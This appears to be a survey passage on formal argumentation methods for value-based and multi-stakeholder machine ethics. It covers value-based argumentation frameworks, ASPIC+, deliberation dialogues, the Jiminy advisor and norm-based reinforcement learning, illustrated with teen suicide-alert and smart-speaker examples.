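The farmer has two arguments for rowing the dog across, one from progress and one from friendship. He ranks his seeds above both values, so the objection that he would lose the seeds defeats both arguments. The argument for rowing the seeds fails because he would lose the chicken. Nothing defeats the argument for rowing the chicken, so he takes the chicken first. On the far bank, waiting or taking the chicken back would repeat an earlier state, so he returns alone. Taking either the seeds or the dog would now promote progress, but taking the dog would also promote friendship, so he takes the dog. He then brings the chicken back, because otherwise the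 dog would eat it. A farmer who ranked friendship above seeds would take the dog on the first trip and lose the seeds.

Atkinson and Bench-Capon point out that the farmer solves the puzzle without looking ahead, but they put some of the foresight into his values. Because bringing a possession back might lead towards a solution, they treat it as a smaller loss than repeating a state. Someone who had not already thought about the puzzle might not have made that distinction.

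In other problems a good first step may lead to a bad last one, so *Value-based Practical Reasoning* (Luo, Liao and Gabbay, 2022) builds arguments about whole plans. In its example, a robot has to reach a pharmacy to buy medicine. It can cut through a neighbour's garden, which demotes the neighbour's privacy. It can keep to the street and cross the road away from the crosswalk, which promotes privacy but demotes safety. Or it can keep to the street, cross safely and then step into water, which promotes privacy and safety but demotes the robot's own good condition. The robot ranks safety first, its condition second and privacy last. The safety argument for the wet route therefore defeats both the objection about getting wet and the privacy argument for crossing dangerously, so the robot takes the wet route. If one step of a plan promotes a value and another demotes it, the method produces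 an argument on each side but does not specify how much each step matters.

These methods can find only arguments that follow from the states and signs someone has entered. The clearest example is the question about legitimacy, where asking whether privacy is a legitimate value is formalized as checking whether privacy belongs to V, the set of values the designer wrote. A teenager who thought the designer had left out a value would have to raise it with a person, because the program could not find her objection.

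### Which premises an agent will argue from

Transition systems produce arguments about actions. ASPIC+ can also represent the arguments that support them, such as the argument that the girl is in danger. Modgil and Prakken's *Reasoning about Preferences in Structured Extended Argumentation Frameworks* defines an ASPIC+ argument as a tree that starts from premises and applies rules to reach a conclusion. An opponent can attack *ordinary premises* but not *axioms*. A strict rule is written a → b, and a defeasible rule, which allows exceptions, is written a ⇒ b. Suppose a defeasible rule leads from the ordinary premise that she wrote about killing herself to the conclusion that she is in danger. An opponent can rebut the conclusion, undercut the step to it, or *undermine* the argument by denying the premise, for example by saying that someone else was using her account.

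An attack on one part of an argument also attacks everything that depends on that part, including here the conclusion that the company should alert her parents. Preferences normally decide whether undermining and rebutting attacks succeed, but undercutting attacks always succeed. Otherwise, a reasoner could accept both an argument and a weaker argument that the first one's rule does not apply.

Preferences enter after the arguments have been built. In *Value-Based Reasoning in ASPIC+* (2024), Wallner, Wyner and Zurek use values earlier, to choose the premises. Each agent sets a minimum score for each value and scores each proposition on each value. If a proposition falls below any minimum, the agent stops using it, drops every defeasible rule that contains it, and adds its negation as a premise. If an agent is indifferent to a value, that value doesn't rule out any proposition.

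Two of their small examples fit together if one gives content to the letters. Ann and Bob are considering the proposition d, that parents may read whatever their children write. Bob's minimums are 2 for safety and 1 for privacy, and he scores d at 3 and 2, so he can argue from it. Ann's minimums are 1 for safety and 3 for privacy, and she scores d at 2 on both. Since 2 is less than 3, she drops it. They start from the same three premises:

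- b: An alert would bring help.
- d: Parents may read whatever their children write.
- f: The girl has described a plan to kill herself.

They also start from the same four defeasible rules:

- f ⇒ a: If she has described a plan, she is in danger.
- a, b ⇒ c: If she is in danger and an alert would bring help, the company should alert her parents.
- d ⇒ c: If parents may read whatever their children write, the company should alert them.
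- c ⇒ e: If the company should alert parents, it should ask for their phone number in advance.

Bob has two arguments for the alert, one from the danger she is in and one from parents' rights. Ann's premises are b, f and "not d", and she no longer has the rule d ⇒ c. She can still argue from f to a, from a and b to c, and from c to e. So both of them accept the alert and the phone number, while Ann's "not d" undermines Bob's argument from parents' rights. Neither has a conflict within their own arguments, and the conflict appears only when they talk to each other.

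Wallner and colleagues think people often argue this way, because people keep their values private and may refuse to use a premise they believe. Someone could grant that killing half of humanity would prevent overpopulation and still refuse to reason from it. But the filter can also remove a premise that people need. Suppose Ann cared so much about privacy that "she is in danger" fell below her minimum. She would then have "she is not in danger" as a premise, and nothing in her own framework would attack it. VAFs prevent such wishful thinking by ranking facts above all other values. Wallner and colleagues' system protects only axioms and what follows from strict rules, and a claim about a stranger's state of mind is too uncertain to be an axiom. Keeping values private is also a drawback for a company that must explain its alerts, because a parent could see which premises the machine used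 but not why it had left others out.

### Attacking an attack

In a VAF, nobody can argue about whether an audience has the right ranking. Modgil and Bench-Capon, in *Metalevel Argumentation*, compare audiences to oracles for this reason. Modgil, in *Reasoning about preferences in argumentation frameworks*, removed the restriction by allowing an argument to attack an attack. An *extended argumentation framework* has three parts,

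EAF = (AR, attacks, D), with D ⊆ AR × attacks,

where D states which argument attacks which attack. If C attacks the attack from A to B, then A does not defeat B for anyone who accepts C. Two arguments that express opposite preferences must also attack each other.

Modgil and Bench-Capon's *Integrating Object and Meta-Level Value Based Argumentation* gives an example about the weather. One person says that London will be dry because the BBC forecast sunshine, and another says that it will be wet because CNN forecast rain. The first adds that the BBC is more trustworthy, which attacks the CNN argument's attack on the BBC argument, so the BBC argument wins for now. The second replies that, according to statistics, CNN is more accurate. These two preferences attack each other. The second person then argues that statistics are a more rational basis for comparison than instinct. This disables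 the trust argument's attack on the accuracy argument, and the only preferred extension contains the rain forecast and the two arguments that support it.

"Safety outranks privacy" can become an argument in the same way. It attacks P's attack on S, and "privacy outranks safety" attacks S's attack on P. At a third level, each audience can become an argument for a complete ranking of the values. Modgil and Bench-Capon show that this reproduces the results of a VAF, provided that no cycle of attacks consists entirely of arguments for the same value. Ten values have more than 3.6 million complete rankings, so listing every ranking is practical only when there are few values.

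Once rankings are arguments, people can object to them. In a debate about fox hunting, someone may rank human enjoyment above animal welfare. Modgil and Bench-Capon imagine an opponent replying that no rational person could promote enjoyment at the animals' expense. This reply attacks every audience with that ranking, and the first speaker can attack it back. Courts also argue about rankings. In *Pierson v Post*, a New York case of 1805, Post was chasing a fox with hounds when Pierson killed it and carried it off. A minority of the judges wanted to encourage hunting as a useful activity, but the majority preferred a clear law that would prevent disputes, and Pierson won. In a later case, a lawyer can cite the decision against anyone who ranks social usefulness above clear law. A VAF can show that the court faced this choice, but it cannot represent the court's decision or its reasons. In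 *Case Law in Extended Argumentation Frameworks*, Bench-Capon and Modgil apply the extended approach to a body of case law.

A dialogue game can let a ranking emerge during the debate. Take again the cycle in which a attacks b, b attacks c, and c attacks a, with property as the value of a and b, and life as the value of c. Argument c is objectively acceptable, but earlier games still forced anyone defending it to choose a ranking. Modgil and Bench-Capon's game avoids this:

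1. The proponent puts forward c, and the opponent answers that b defeats it.
2. The proponent says that life outranks property, so b's attack fails. The opponent's only reply is that property outranks life.
3. The proponent withdraws the claim about life and argues that a defeats b.
4. To save b, the opponent would have to say that c defeats a. But c promotes life and a promotes property, so this attack fails under the ranking the opponent has just asserted.

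The proponent wins without holding any ranking of values. The method depends on keeping the opponent to a claim made two moves earlier, so it suits a formal game better than a conversation with a frightened parent.

In all these systems, an attack can fail because the argument under attack is stronger. *Repairing Preference-Based Argumentation Frameworks* argues that this can give unintended results in preference-based frameworks, VAFs and extended frameworks, because a reasoner may accept both sides of a conflict. Modgil and Bench-Capon allow this for some decisions, like the "even though" choices in a VAF, but not for beliefs that contradict each other. Modgil and Prakken built extended frameworks from ASPIC+ arguments and showed that, under suitable conditions, the conclusions a reasoner accepts together are consistent. In *Abstract Argumentation with Conditional Preferences*, Bernreiter,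 Dvořák and Woltran (2022) instead let each set of arguments have its own preferences, without attacks on attacks.

### What stops the arguing about rankings

A defence of the claim that safety outranks privacy may itself need defending, and so on. In *Metalevel Argumentation*, Modgil and Bench-Capon allow attacks on attacks to any depth. The usual formal remedy is to limit the number of levels. In Modgil and Prakken's *bounded hierarchical* frameworks, arguments can attack attacks only on the level immediately below. Nothing attacks the attacks at the top level, so that level is an ordinary Dung framework. A program can work out which arguments to accept there, use the result to settle which attacks succeed one level down, and continue to the bottom.

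This guarantees that the procedure ends, but not that it reaches a decision. Suppose the top level contains only "safety outranks privacy" and "privacy outranks safety". They attack each other, which reproduces the original dilemma, with two preferred extensions, one containing S and one containing P, and an empty grounded extension. Moving up a level helps only if someone finds a reason for one ranking that the other side already accepts or cannot answer. The weather dispute ends because nobody challenges the use of statistics. A lower court may have to follow a precedent even if its judges dislike the ranking behind it. The hunter, by contrast, can deny that it is irrational to rank enjoyment above animal welfare.

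Critical questions make it harder to end a debate. In Young, Kokciyan and colleagues (2018), *Instantiating metalevel argumentation frameworks*, a patient named Eric reads his doctor's handwritten diagnosis of "TIA", a mini-stroke, and thinks it may say "TIN", a kidney inflammation. His question moves the burden of proof to the doctor, and the argument for a mini-stroke is not justified until she answers. Young and colleagues represent this shift as an attack. The rule is sensible for a medical report, but in an emergency it would let anyone hold up an alert by asking one question after another.

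Atkinson and colleagues accept that justification never finally ends, because someone can always raise a new challenge. In practice a deadline, a court or a designer ends the discussion. That does not prove the ranking correct, but people also accept most factual claims without proof until someone finds a good objection. The possibility of endless challenges is therefore a weak reason to reject arguing about rankings. It is a better reason to record which objections to a ranking have been answered, and to decide in advance who may reopen the question and what the machine does in the meantime.

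### Weights on facts instead of principles

In *Weighted Assumption Based Argumentation to reason about ethical principles and actions*, Baldi, D'Asaro and colleagues (2025) try to avoid ranking principles. In their version of assumption-based argumentation, ethical principles are the assumptions, and only the facts of the case carry weights. In their example, a care robot brings medication to a patient who refuses it. Beneficence, the principle of promoting her well-being, supports giving the medication, and autonomy supports respecting her refusal. Without weights, there are two stable extensions (conflict-free sets that attack everything outside them), each containing one principle.

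The facts are the risk of physical harm, with weight 7 out of 10, and the patient's refusal, with weight 9. An argument is as strong as its weakest fact, so the argument for giving the medication weighs 7 and the argument for withholding it weighs 9. Each principle's attack on the other uses both facts and therefore weighs 7. The user can set an *inconsistency budget*, a limit on the weight of the attacks that the program may ignore. Baldi and colleagues count only the heaviest ignored attack against this budget, so a budget of 7 lets the program ignore both attacks and keep both principles. But the resulting set of accepted arguments supports both giving and withholding the medication, and the robot cannot do both. Baldi and colleagues then compare the two actions and slightly favour withholding, by 9 to 7, but a human operator can overrule the recommendation.

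The patient in the example also has reduced mental capacity, which raises the estimated risk of harm but leaves the weight of her refusal unchanged. A clinician might well think that it makes her refusal less binding, which in ASPIC+ would be an undercutting attack on the step from her refusal to withholding the medication. Comparing 9 with 7 also assumes that a point of reluctance counts for as much as a point of risk. If the designer had scored reluctance out of 5 instead of 10, the same refusal would weigh 4.5, and the robot would favour giving the medication. The choice of scales therefore largely determines how autonomy ranks against beneficence, and a patient who disagreed with the result would have to argue about the scales.

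## Agreeing on an action without agreeing on values

People who would never agree on how to rank safety and privacy may still agree on what to do about the teenager's messages. A clinician might want a trained counsellor to phone her because that is the quickest way to find out whether she is in danger. A privacy advocate might want the same call because it doesn't reveal her secret to her parents. Neither has to accept the other's reason, since they only need to agree on an action, and ranking the values the same way is just one way to do that.

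People who rank values differently can also agree on an objectively acceptable argument in a VAF, but only if they all start from the same graph. Some research on deliberation drops this condition and lets each party keep its own arguments and ranking. The dialogue only has to produce an action that everyone accepts.

### Whose ranking decides

*Distinctive features of persuasion and deliberation dialogues* compares the two kinds of dialogue by applying both to the same choice. Three colleagues at a conference can eat at the Thai Palace, an Italian restaurant called La Zingara, or a fast-food place called Nosh. Each has a private rule for choosing. Harry wants Thai food, George wants good food at the lowest total cost, and Jane wants food that is both good and healthy.

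In the persuasion dialogue, Harry proposes the Thai Palace and has to satisfy George and Jane. He reports a colleague's praise of the cooking and points out that Thai food contains a lot of vegetables. When George objects to the taxi fare, Harry answers that a $15 meal and a $10 taxi cost no more than a $25 meal at La Zingara. George and Jane accept. Harry's love of Thai food does not help him, because people who are open to persuasion may judge by their own criteria and ignore the persuader's. In *Agreeing to Differ*, Bench-Capon notes that speakers may therefore have to offer reasons that do not persuade them personally. He considers this sincere as long as they believe the conclusion on other grounds.

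In the deliberation, the three suggest features the group should look for in a restaurant, and nobody has a proposal of their own to defend. A feature counts once a second person endorses it. They settle on good food, atmosphere and wine, which rules out Nosh, and then choose the closer of the two remaining restaurants, La Zingara. The people, their tastes and the facts are the same in both dialogues, but in the other one Harry only has to show that the Thai Palace meets George's and Jane's standards, while here the group looks for the restaurant that best fits a standard they have built together.

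The paper classifies public debates about what to do as persuasion if the debaters have no power to carry out the decision, even though such debates look like deliberation. By this test, newspaper columnists who argue over OpenAI's alerts are trying to persuade the company. They would be deliberating with OpenAI only if it joined the debate and gave up its right to decide by its own ranking.

A hearer who confuses persuasion with deliberation can lose the right to insist on his own test. A persuader who sees that his option fails that test may try to turn the conversation into a deliberation, where the hearer no longer has this right. A company that had failed to convince parents could do this by asking them to consider what was best for everybody, including the company. Deliberation still offers some protection, because the group has to adopt any criterion that one member can defend as essential.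 For example, if one diner has a train to catch, the group must find somewhere with quick service or give up eating together.

In *Demonstrating the Distinctions Between Persuasion and Deliberation Dialogues*, Kirchev, Atkinson and Bench-Capon implemented both types of dialogue in software and found a gap in the rules. Agents could make claims only about options they found acceptable, so they could not object to the others. The program needed an additional move, the counterclaim.

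### Eight stages of deliberation

*A Framework for Deliberation Dialogues* (Hitchcock, McBurney and Parsons, 2001) proposed the first formal model of deliberation in general. The model has eight stages, which explains the title of the journal version, *The eightfold way of deliberation dialogue* (McBurney, Hitchcock and Parsons, 2007).

| Stage | What participants do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Open | Raise a question about what to do | What should the company do when a teenager mentions suicide? |
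| Inform | Discuss goals, constraints, facts and the *perspectives* from which to judge proposals | Safety and privacy both matter, and some parents are violent. |
| Propose | Suggest actions | Email the parents. |
| Consider | Comment on the proposals from each perspective | An email does badly on privacy. |
| Revise | Change the question, goals, constraints, perspectives or proposals, and check facts | Have a counsellor phone her first. |
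| Recommend | Put one action to the group, which accepts it or does not | Does everyone accept the phone call? |
| Confirm | Confirm acceptance, one by one | Everyone does. |
| Close | Leave the dialogue | |

Only the first and last stages have to occur. Participants must inform each other before they propose anything, and someone must propose an action before anyone can consider, revise, recommend or confirm one. Otherwise, they can return to any stage after the opening as often as they like until they all confirm an action. The model requires unanimity, though Hitchcock and colleagues say a group could vote instead.

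The freedom to go back comes from the philosopher Harald Wohlrapp, who thought a good objection should often change a proposal instead of defeating it. For example, if critics of a law permitting euthanasia fear that malicious relatives will abuse it, its supporters can amend it to require that the patient be of sound mind and consent in advance.

The moves differ mainly in what they add to the speaker's public commitments.

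| Move | Meaning | Effect on the speaker's commitments |
|---|---|---|
| open, enter | Start or join a dialogue on a question | None, not even to its being the right question |
| propose | Suggest a fact, goal, perspective, action or the like | None |
| assert | State one of these as a position | Adds the statement |
| prefer | Put one action above another, once someone has evaluated both | Adds the preference |
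| ask to justify | Challenge another participant's assertion | None, but the other must retract it or argue for it |
| move | Ask everyone to pronounce on an action | Adds the action |
| retract | Take back an assertion, a preference or a "move" | Removes it |
| withdraw | Leave | None |

Because proposing commits the speaker to nothing, participants can suggest ideas they are not ready to defend. Hitchcock and colleagues wanted this freedom because the best option for a group may depend on information that no member has alone. If people could propose only what they could already justify to themselves, such an option might never come up.

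Their example is a discussion of possible health risks from mobile phones. One participant proposes a ban on sales, and another proposes doing nothing. The first asserts that a ban carries the lowest risk, and the second that it is expensive. The first then suggests limiting phone use. A third participant objects that this is impractical, and the first says they prefer the ban to the limit. The example ends before any decision. The participants can say that risk and cost both matter, but they have no moves designed for arguing about which matters more. Hitchcock and colleagues left that for later work. They also listed the kinds of mechanism a software agent would need to choose its next move, but did not specify how these would work.

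Walton, Toniolo and Norman object in *Dialectical Models of Deliberation, Problem Solving and Decision Making* that models of deliberation tend to fix the issue at the start. In one of their examples, Jack and Jane are choosing between chocolate and vanilla ice cream when the shop owner brings out cherry. The eight-stage model seems able to handle this, because anyone can go back and propose cherry. The objection applies more strongly to systems in which each agent's options are fixed before the dialogue begins.

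### Two agents with private rankings

The system of Black and Atkinson, in *Agreeing what to do*, is of this second kind, but it does tell an agent what to say next. Two agents share a goal, such as having dinner together. They agree on the relevant facts and do not mislead each other. Each has a private model of what its possible actions would do and a private, complete ranking of values. They do not have to build a common standard, as the three colleagues did. An argument has four parts,

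A = ⟨a, p, v, s⟩,

where a is an action, p the goal it achieves, v a value, and s the sign, + or –, of the action's effect on that value. For example, ⟨Italian, dinner, cost, +⟩ means that the agents should have dinner at the Italian restaurant because it is cheap. An argument with a minus sign is an objection to the action. Among arguments about the same goal, there are three kinds of attack:

- An objection to an action attacks every argument for that action, and they do not attack it back.
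- Two arguments for the same action attack each other if they appeal to different values.
- Two arguments for different actions attack each other.

Black and Atkinson include the second rule, even though both arguments recommend the same action, because an agent may accept an action for one reason and reject another reason for it. The other agent can learn from this what the first agent values.

An objection defeats an argument unless the agent ranks the argument's value above the objection's. When two arguments attack each other, one defeats the other only if the agent ranks its value higher. Two arguments for the same value therefore do not defeat each other, as they would in an ordinary VAF. Trevor, who could avoid boredom equally well by train or by plane, had two rival extensions in a VAF, but in this system he could accept both options.

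Nothing attacks an objection, so these definitions reduce to a test with two steps:

1. Cross out every argument for an action unless its value ranks above the value of every objection to that action.
2. Of the arguments that remain, keep those for the highest-ranked value. The actions they support are acceptable.

An agent applies this test to its own arguments and to those the other agent has stated, so the result can change during the dialogue.

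After one agent opens the dialogue, they take turns and have three moves. They can *assert* an argument that neither has stated before, *agree* to an action, or *close*. An agent can agree to an action that the other has proposed or has just agreed to. If it has already agreed to an action without success, it must normally state a new argument before agreeing to that action again. Two consecutive agreements to the same action end the dialogue successfully, and two consecutive closes end it in failure. The strategy tells each agent to make the first of these moves that is available:

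1. Agree to an acceptable action.
2. Propose an acceptable action by stating an argument for it.
3. Object to an action that someone has proposed and that is not acceptable.
4. Close.

In the original version, an agent with several arguments to choose from at one step may pick any of them.

### The restaurant dialogue

Black and Atkinson's example has two agents, here called Ada and Ben, who want to have dinner together.

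| | Ada | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking, highest first | distance, Ada's enjoyment, cost, Ben's enjoyment | cost, Ben's enjoyment, Ada's enjoyment, distance |
| For the Italian restaurant | It is near, it is cheap, and Ada would enjoy it. | – |
| For the Chinese restaurant | – | It is cheap, and Ben would enjoy it. |
| Objection | Ada would not enjoy the Chinese. | Ben would not enjoy the Italian. |

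The dialogue then goes as follows:

1. Ada opens it.
2. Ben accepts only the Chinese restaurant, so he has to argue for it. He says that it is cheap.
3. Ada ranks her own enjoyment above cost, so her objection defeats his argument. She still accepts only the Italian restaurant, and says that it is cheap.
4. Ben ranks cost above his own enjoyment, so her argument survives his objection. He now accepts both restaurants. The strategy puts agreeing before arguing, so he agrees to the Italian one.
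5. Ada agrees too.

Ada is happy to go to the restaurant because it is near, and Ben is happy to go because it is cheap. They agree without Ada mentioning the distance or Ben mentioning that he won't enjoy the food. If Ada had said in step 3 that the restaurant was near, Ben's objection would have defeated her argument, and the dialogue would have taken longer.

Such an agreement lasts only as long as each party's reason for it does. If the Italian restaurant raised its prices, Ben would have no reason to go, though Ada's reason would be unaffected. The agreement also covers only one choice. Ada and Ben would have to start again for tomorrow's dinner, while the three colleagues could apply their standard again. A company with millions of users could not hold a new dialogue about every conversation, so the parties would have to agree on a whole alert policy as their single action.

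### Three guarantees

Black and Atkinson prove three properties of dialogues in which both agents follow the strategy.

Every dialogue ends, because the agents have finitely many actions and values and therefore finitely many arguments. They can't repeat an argument, and they can't keep agreeing to the same action without stating something new. Eventually they either agree or run out of moves and close the dialogue.

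*Any agreement is acceptable to both agents.* This follows at once, because the strategy lets an agent agree only to actions it finds acceptable.

*If some action is acceptable to both agents at the end, the dialogue ends in agreement.* Suppose instead that both agents closed without agreeing. The strategy lets an agent close only after it has stated all its arguments for the actions it accepts, so one of them must have stated an argument for this action. The rules would then have let the other agree to it, unless that agent had already done so and had said nothing new since. But in that case its partner had heard nothing new, so the partner must already have accepted the action and would have agreed in reply.

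The third property is weaker than it looks, because what is acceptable "at the end" depends on what the agents have told each other, and an agent may have left out an argument that would have convinced another.

### A badly chosen argument

Black and Atkinson show this with an example about a single action, using letters as symbols. The example is easier to follow if the action is going to a Thai restaurant and Ada and Ben have new rankings.

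| | Ada | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking, highest first | health, quiet, cost, distance | distance, quiet, cost, health |
| Knows about the Thai restaurant | It is near but noisy. | It is cheap and healthy. |

If Ada and Ben pooled everything they know, both would accept the restaurant, Ada because it is healthy and Ben because it is near. Each ranks that value above quiet. But they do not pool what they know. After Ada opens the dialogue, Ben accepts the restaurant and can argue either that it is cheap or that it is healthy. Suppose he says that it is cheap. Ada ranks quiet above cost, so she does not accept it and, following the strategy, she objects that it is noisy. Ben ranks quiet above both cost and health, so he no longer accepts it either. He may argue only for actions he accepts, so he can no longer tell Ada that the food is healthy. They both close the dialogue.

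If Ben had started with health, he and Ada would both have agreed at once. Ada could also have kept Ben in favour of the restaurant by saying that it was near, but under the strategy she could not argue for a place she had not accepted. Hitchcock and colleagues warned against this restriction. When an action is acceptable to neither agent at the start, the restriction can keep both from ever proposing it, although an agent that argued only for what it wanted would be easy to understand and trust.

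### Modelling what the other party values

In the first version of the system, Ben's choice between his two arguments was arbitrary. *Choosing persuasive arguments for action* (Black and Atkinson, 2011) lets him choose the one most likely to convince Ada. To do this, he has to guess her *winning value*, the value behind the arguments she would accept if she knew everything both of them know. An agent has at most one winning value, because the second step of the test keeps arguments for only one value. It isn't always the agent's highest value, since there may be no good argument for that one.

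The speaker keeps a number between 0 and 1 for each value, estimating how likely that value is to be the other agent's winning value, and chooses an argument for the value with the highest number. If the other agent does not agree, the speaker lowers that number by an amount that depends on which arguments the speaker has left.

| Unstated arguments for that value? | Unstated objections to any action? | Change |
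|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | minus 0.1 |
| yes | no | minus 0.2 |
| no | yes | minus 0.4 |
| no | no | set to 0 |

Unstated objections matter because the other agent may be insisting on a different action. If the speaker can still persuade that agent to give up its action, the value may prevail.

In Black and Atkinson's example, Ada and Ben want to do something together on Saturday. Ada ranks company first, then distance, variety and money, and Ben ranks them in the reverse order. Ada starts by giving company 1, distance 0.9, and variety and money 0.8 each. She first suggests a restaurant, for the company. Ben objects that it is far away, and she lowers company to 0.8. Distance now has the highest number, so she suggests a picnic because it would be nearby. Ben ranks variety above distance and objects that a picnic would not make a change. Ada lowers distance to 0.7. (By the rule in the table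 it should fall to 0, because she has no other argument from distance, but her next choice would be the same.) Company and money are now level, and she argues from money that a picnic is cheap. Ben agrees because he ranks money above variety, and Ada agrees because she wants the company.

Suppose some action would be acceptable to both agents if they pooled their arguments. Black and Atkinson prove that the dialogue will end in agreement if one agent accepts this action at some point and knows which value would win the other over. In the Thai restaurant example, Ben only has to know that health would win Ada over. The result doesn't cover how he could know this. The reductions in the table are rough choices that Black and Atkinson expected to refine, and they had no rule yet for raising a number. *An empirical study of a deliberation dialogue system* later used simulation to examine performance.

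The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the agents agree on the right action. Another of Black and Atkinson's abstract examples, again illustrated here with restaurants, is a choice between an Italian restaurant with a nice atmosphere and a Thai one with quick service.

| | Ada | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking, highest first | cost, speed, atmosphere, quiet | quiet, speed, atmosphere, cost |
| Knows | The Italian has atmosphere, and the Thai is noisy. | The Thai is quick but expensive. |

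Ben proposes the Thai restaurant because it is quick. Ada ranks speed above atmosphere and quiet, so she agrees, and they go. Ben then finds it too noisy and Ada finds it too expensive. If they had known all the facts, both would have rejected it and accepted the Italian restaurant. Ada knew about the noise and Ben knew about the price, but neither had a reason of their own to mention what they knew.

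The same thing could happen with an alert policy. Suppose the company knows that its emails often go to an inbox the whole family shares. If it cares little about privacy, the strategy gives it no reason to tell the privacy advocate, who might then accept a policy she would otherwise have refused. Black and Atkinson say their strategy is unsuitable where the outcome must be acceptable to everyone given all the facts. The obvious fix is to require the parties to state every relevant argument, including objections that do not trouble them, while letting each keep its own ranking. Hitchcock and colleagues expect this openness from the start, and would call a discussion in which the parties withhold information a negotiation.

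### One option each

Agents can still disagree after disclosing all their arguments. Suppose one agent has only the argument ⟨a₁, p, v₁, +⟩, the other has only ⟨a₂, p, v₂, +⟩, and each ranks the value in its own argument first. Neither agent can convince the other, whatever order they speak in and however well they know each other's values. The dispute over whether to tell the girl's parents for her safety or tell nobody for her privacy has this form. Black and Atkinson call it an impasse and suggest a further dialogue in which the agents could offer concessions on their rankings.

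The agents can also look for a third action that both accept. If a counsellor's phone call would protect the girl and also keep her secret, the agent that puts safety first would find it as acceptable as the alert, and the agent that puts privacy first would find it as acceptable as silence. However, like a VAF, the test does not account for how much an action promotes a value, so a call that made her only slightly safer would also pass. The agents can consider the phone call only if at least one of their models already includes it.

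## Combining the moral rules of several stakeholders

The dialogues described so far need parties who are available to answer. A smart speaker that records what sounds like a plan for an attack, for example, can't consult its owner, its manufacturer and the legislature before deciding whether to tell the police. In *The Jiminy Advisor*, Liao, Pardo and colleagues (2023) propose giving the machine a model of each stakeholder's moral rules in advance and having a program work out how the rules interact. They call the program Jiminy, after the cricket who serves as Pinocchio's conscience.

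They did not want to settle moral questions by majority vote or by a fixed order, such as one that always put the law above the manufacturer. Any stakeholder who always made the final decision would tend to write rules that suited itself. People also want different things in different roles. As pedestrians, they would like a self-driving car to sacrifice its one passenger to save several people on foot, but few would buy that car.

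### Norms and arguments

In Jiminy, a stakeholder is a set of conditional rules, or *norms*, of three kinds.

| Kind of norm | What it yields | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regulative | An obligation | If a device collects user data, it should protect its users' privacy. |
| Permissive | A permission, which makes an exception to an obligation | A professional may break a client's confidence if the client is a danger to others. |
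| Constitutive | An institutional fact, which holds because some rule says so | A company registered in Norway counts as doing business there legally. |

The program starts from observed facts, applies constitutive norms as often as it can, and may then apply one regulative or permissive norm. Each resulting chain is a structured argument. An obligation can't be a premise for a further step, because a company that ought to register may not have registered.

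All stakeholders share one list of which conclusions conflict. Observed facts outrank institutional facts, and both outrank obligations. Permissions also outrank obligations. Obligations have equal rank, so if two obligations each conflict with the other, the arguments for them defeat each other. Stakeholders may also disagree about how to classify a situation, such as whether a conversation counts as blasphemy. The program concentrates on *moral dilemmas*, in which different extensions contain conflicting obligations.

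### The smart speaker

In the main example of Liao and colleagues, a smart speaker collects user data and has found signs of a critical danger to society. Its manufacturer is registered in Norway. The three stakeholders are the legal code, the user and the manufacturer, and their norms produce four arguments about what the speaker should do.

| Argument | Conclusion | Whose norm | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
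| Law | Comply with the law. | Legal code | Privacy |
| Privacy | Protect the users' privacy. | User | Law, Collect, Report |
| Report | Report the threat to the authorities. | User | – |
| Collect | Collect data without the users' permission. | Manufacturer | Law, Privacy |

The program first considers each stakeholder alone. It derives the recommendation Law from the legal code and Collect from the manufacturer's norms. The user has norms for both Privacy and Report, but Privacy attacks Report and not the reverse, so the user's recommendation is Privacy. These three recommendations conflict with one another, so Jiminy then takes up to three steps to resolve the dilemma.

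| Step | Change to the graph | Obligations in each preferred extension |
|---|---|---|
| Combine the arguments | Adds attacks between different stakeholders' arguments | {Collect, Report} or {Privacy} |
| Pool the norms | Adds arguments that use several stakeholders' norms, with their attacks | {Law, Report, GDPR} or {Collect, Report} or {Privacy, GDPR} |
| Apply precedence rules | Removes, reverses or adds attacks | {Law, Report, GDPR} |

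*Combining the arguments* puts all four in one graph. Collect defeats Law, and Law can't attack it back, so Law can be accepted only alongside an argument that defeats Collect. Only Privacy does, but it also conflicts with Law, so Law can't be accepted. The remaining choice is between Collect and Privacy. If Collect is accepted, it also reinstates Report by defeating Privacy.

*Pooling the norms* lets one stakeholder's rules use another's conclusions as premises. The manufacturer's model treats a company registered in Norway as legally doing business there. The legal code requires any such business to comply with the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. Neither stakeholder could derive this obligation alone. The new argument (GDPR) and Collect attack each other, so Law now has a defender. This makes the dilemma worse, because the speaker now has three options instead of two.

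Combining stakeholders' norms can also resolve a conflict. In a variant, the legal code contains no GDPR norm but permits companies doing business in Norway not to protect users' privacy. Together with the manufacturer's classification, this yields a permission that defeats both Privacy and Collect. In the only extension, the speaker should comply with the law and report the threat.

*Precedence rules* are norms about the stakeholders, and Jiminy uses them only if the other two steps fail. The example has three: the legal code takes precedence over the manufacturer if the device collects user data, the legal code takes precedence over the user if there are signs of critical danger, and the user takes precedence over the legal code if there are no such signs. The first two apply here. Privacy and Collect no longer defeat Law, Collect no longer defeats GDPR, and Law now defeats Collect as well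 as Privacy. With Privacy defeated, no remaining argument defeats Report, so the speaker reports the conversation.

No stakeholder's own model recommends reporting the user. The legal code and the manufacturer have no norm about reporting threats, and the user's model has one but lets privacy override it. The speaker reports the user under the user's norm because the legal code defeats the user's reason for not applying it. Liao and colleagues call such a result a moral agreement, but it means only that the graph no longer contains conflicting obligations. In Black and Atkinson's dialogues, by contrast, each agent has to find the action acceptable.

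If a dilemma remains after all three steps, Jiminy can either let the machine choose or give it the obligations from as many compatible extensions as possible. A self-driving car can't always wait for the last step, so Jiminy can also return the best recommendation it has found by a deadline.

### Training an agent with stakeholder models

Jiminy selects actions before the machine acts and does not account for probabilities. An action that satisfies every norm now may lead to a situation in which the machine has to violate one. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, a doctoral thesis by Alcaraz (2026), addresses this by using the stakeholder models during training. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. Alcaraz's system, π-NoCCHIO, uses the stakeholder models to evaluate the result of each action, one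 norm at a time, by working out whether the norm has an exception in that situation. If the norm belongs to the grounded extension and the agent has not complied with it, the agent receives a signal of –1.

For example, a norm might forbid stopping on the road. The taxi company's model contains an exception for taxis, and the police model contains the counterargument that the exception lapses if there is a parking space nearby. A taxi that stops on the road beside a car park therefore violates the norm.

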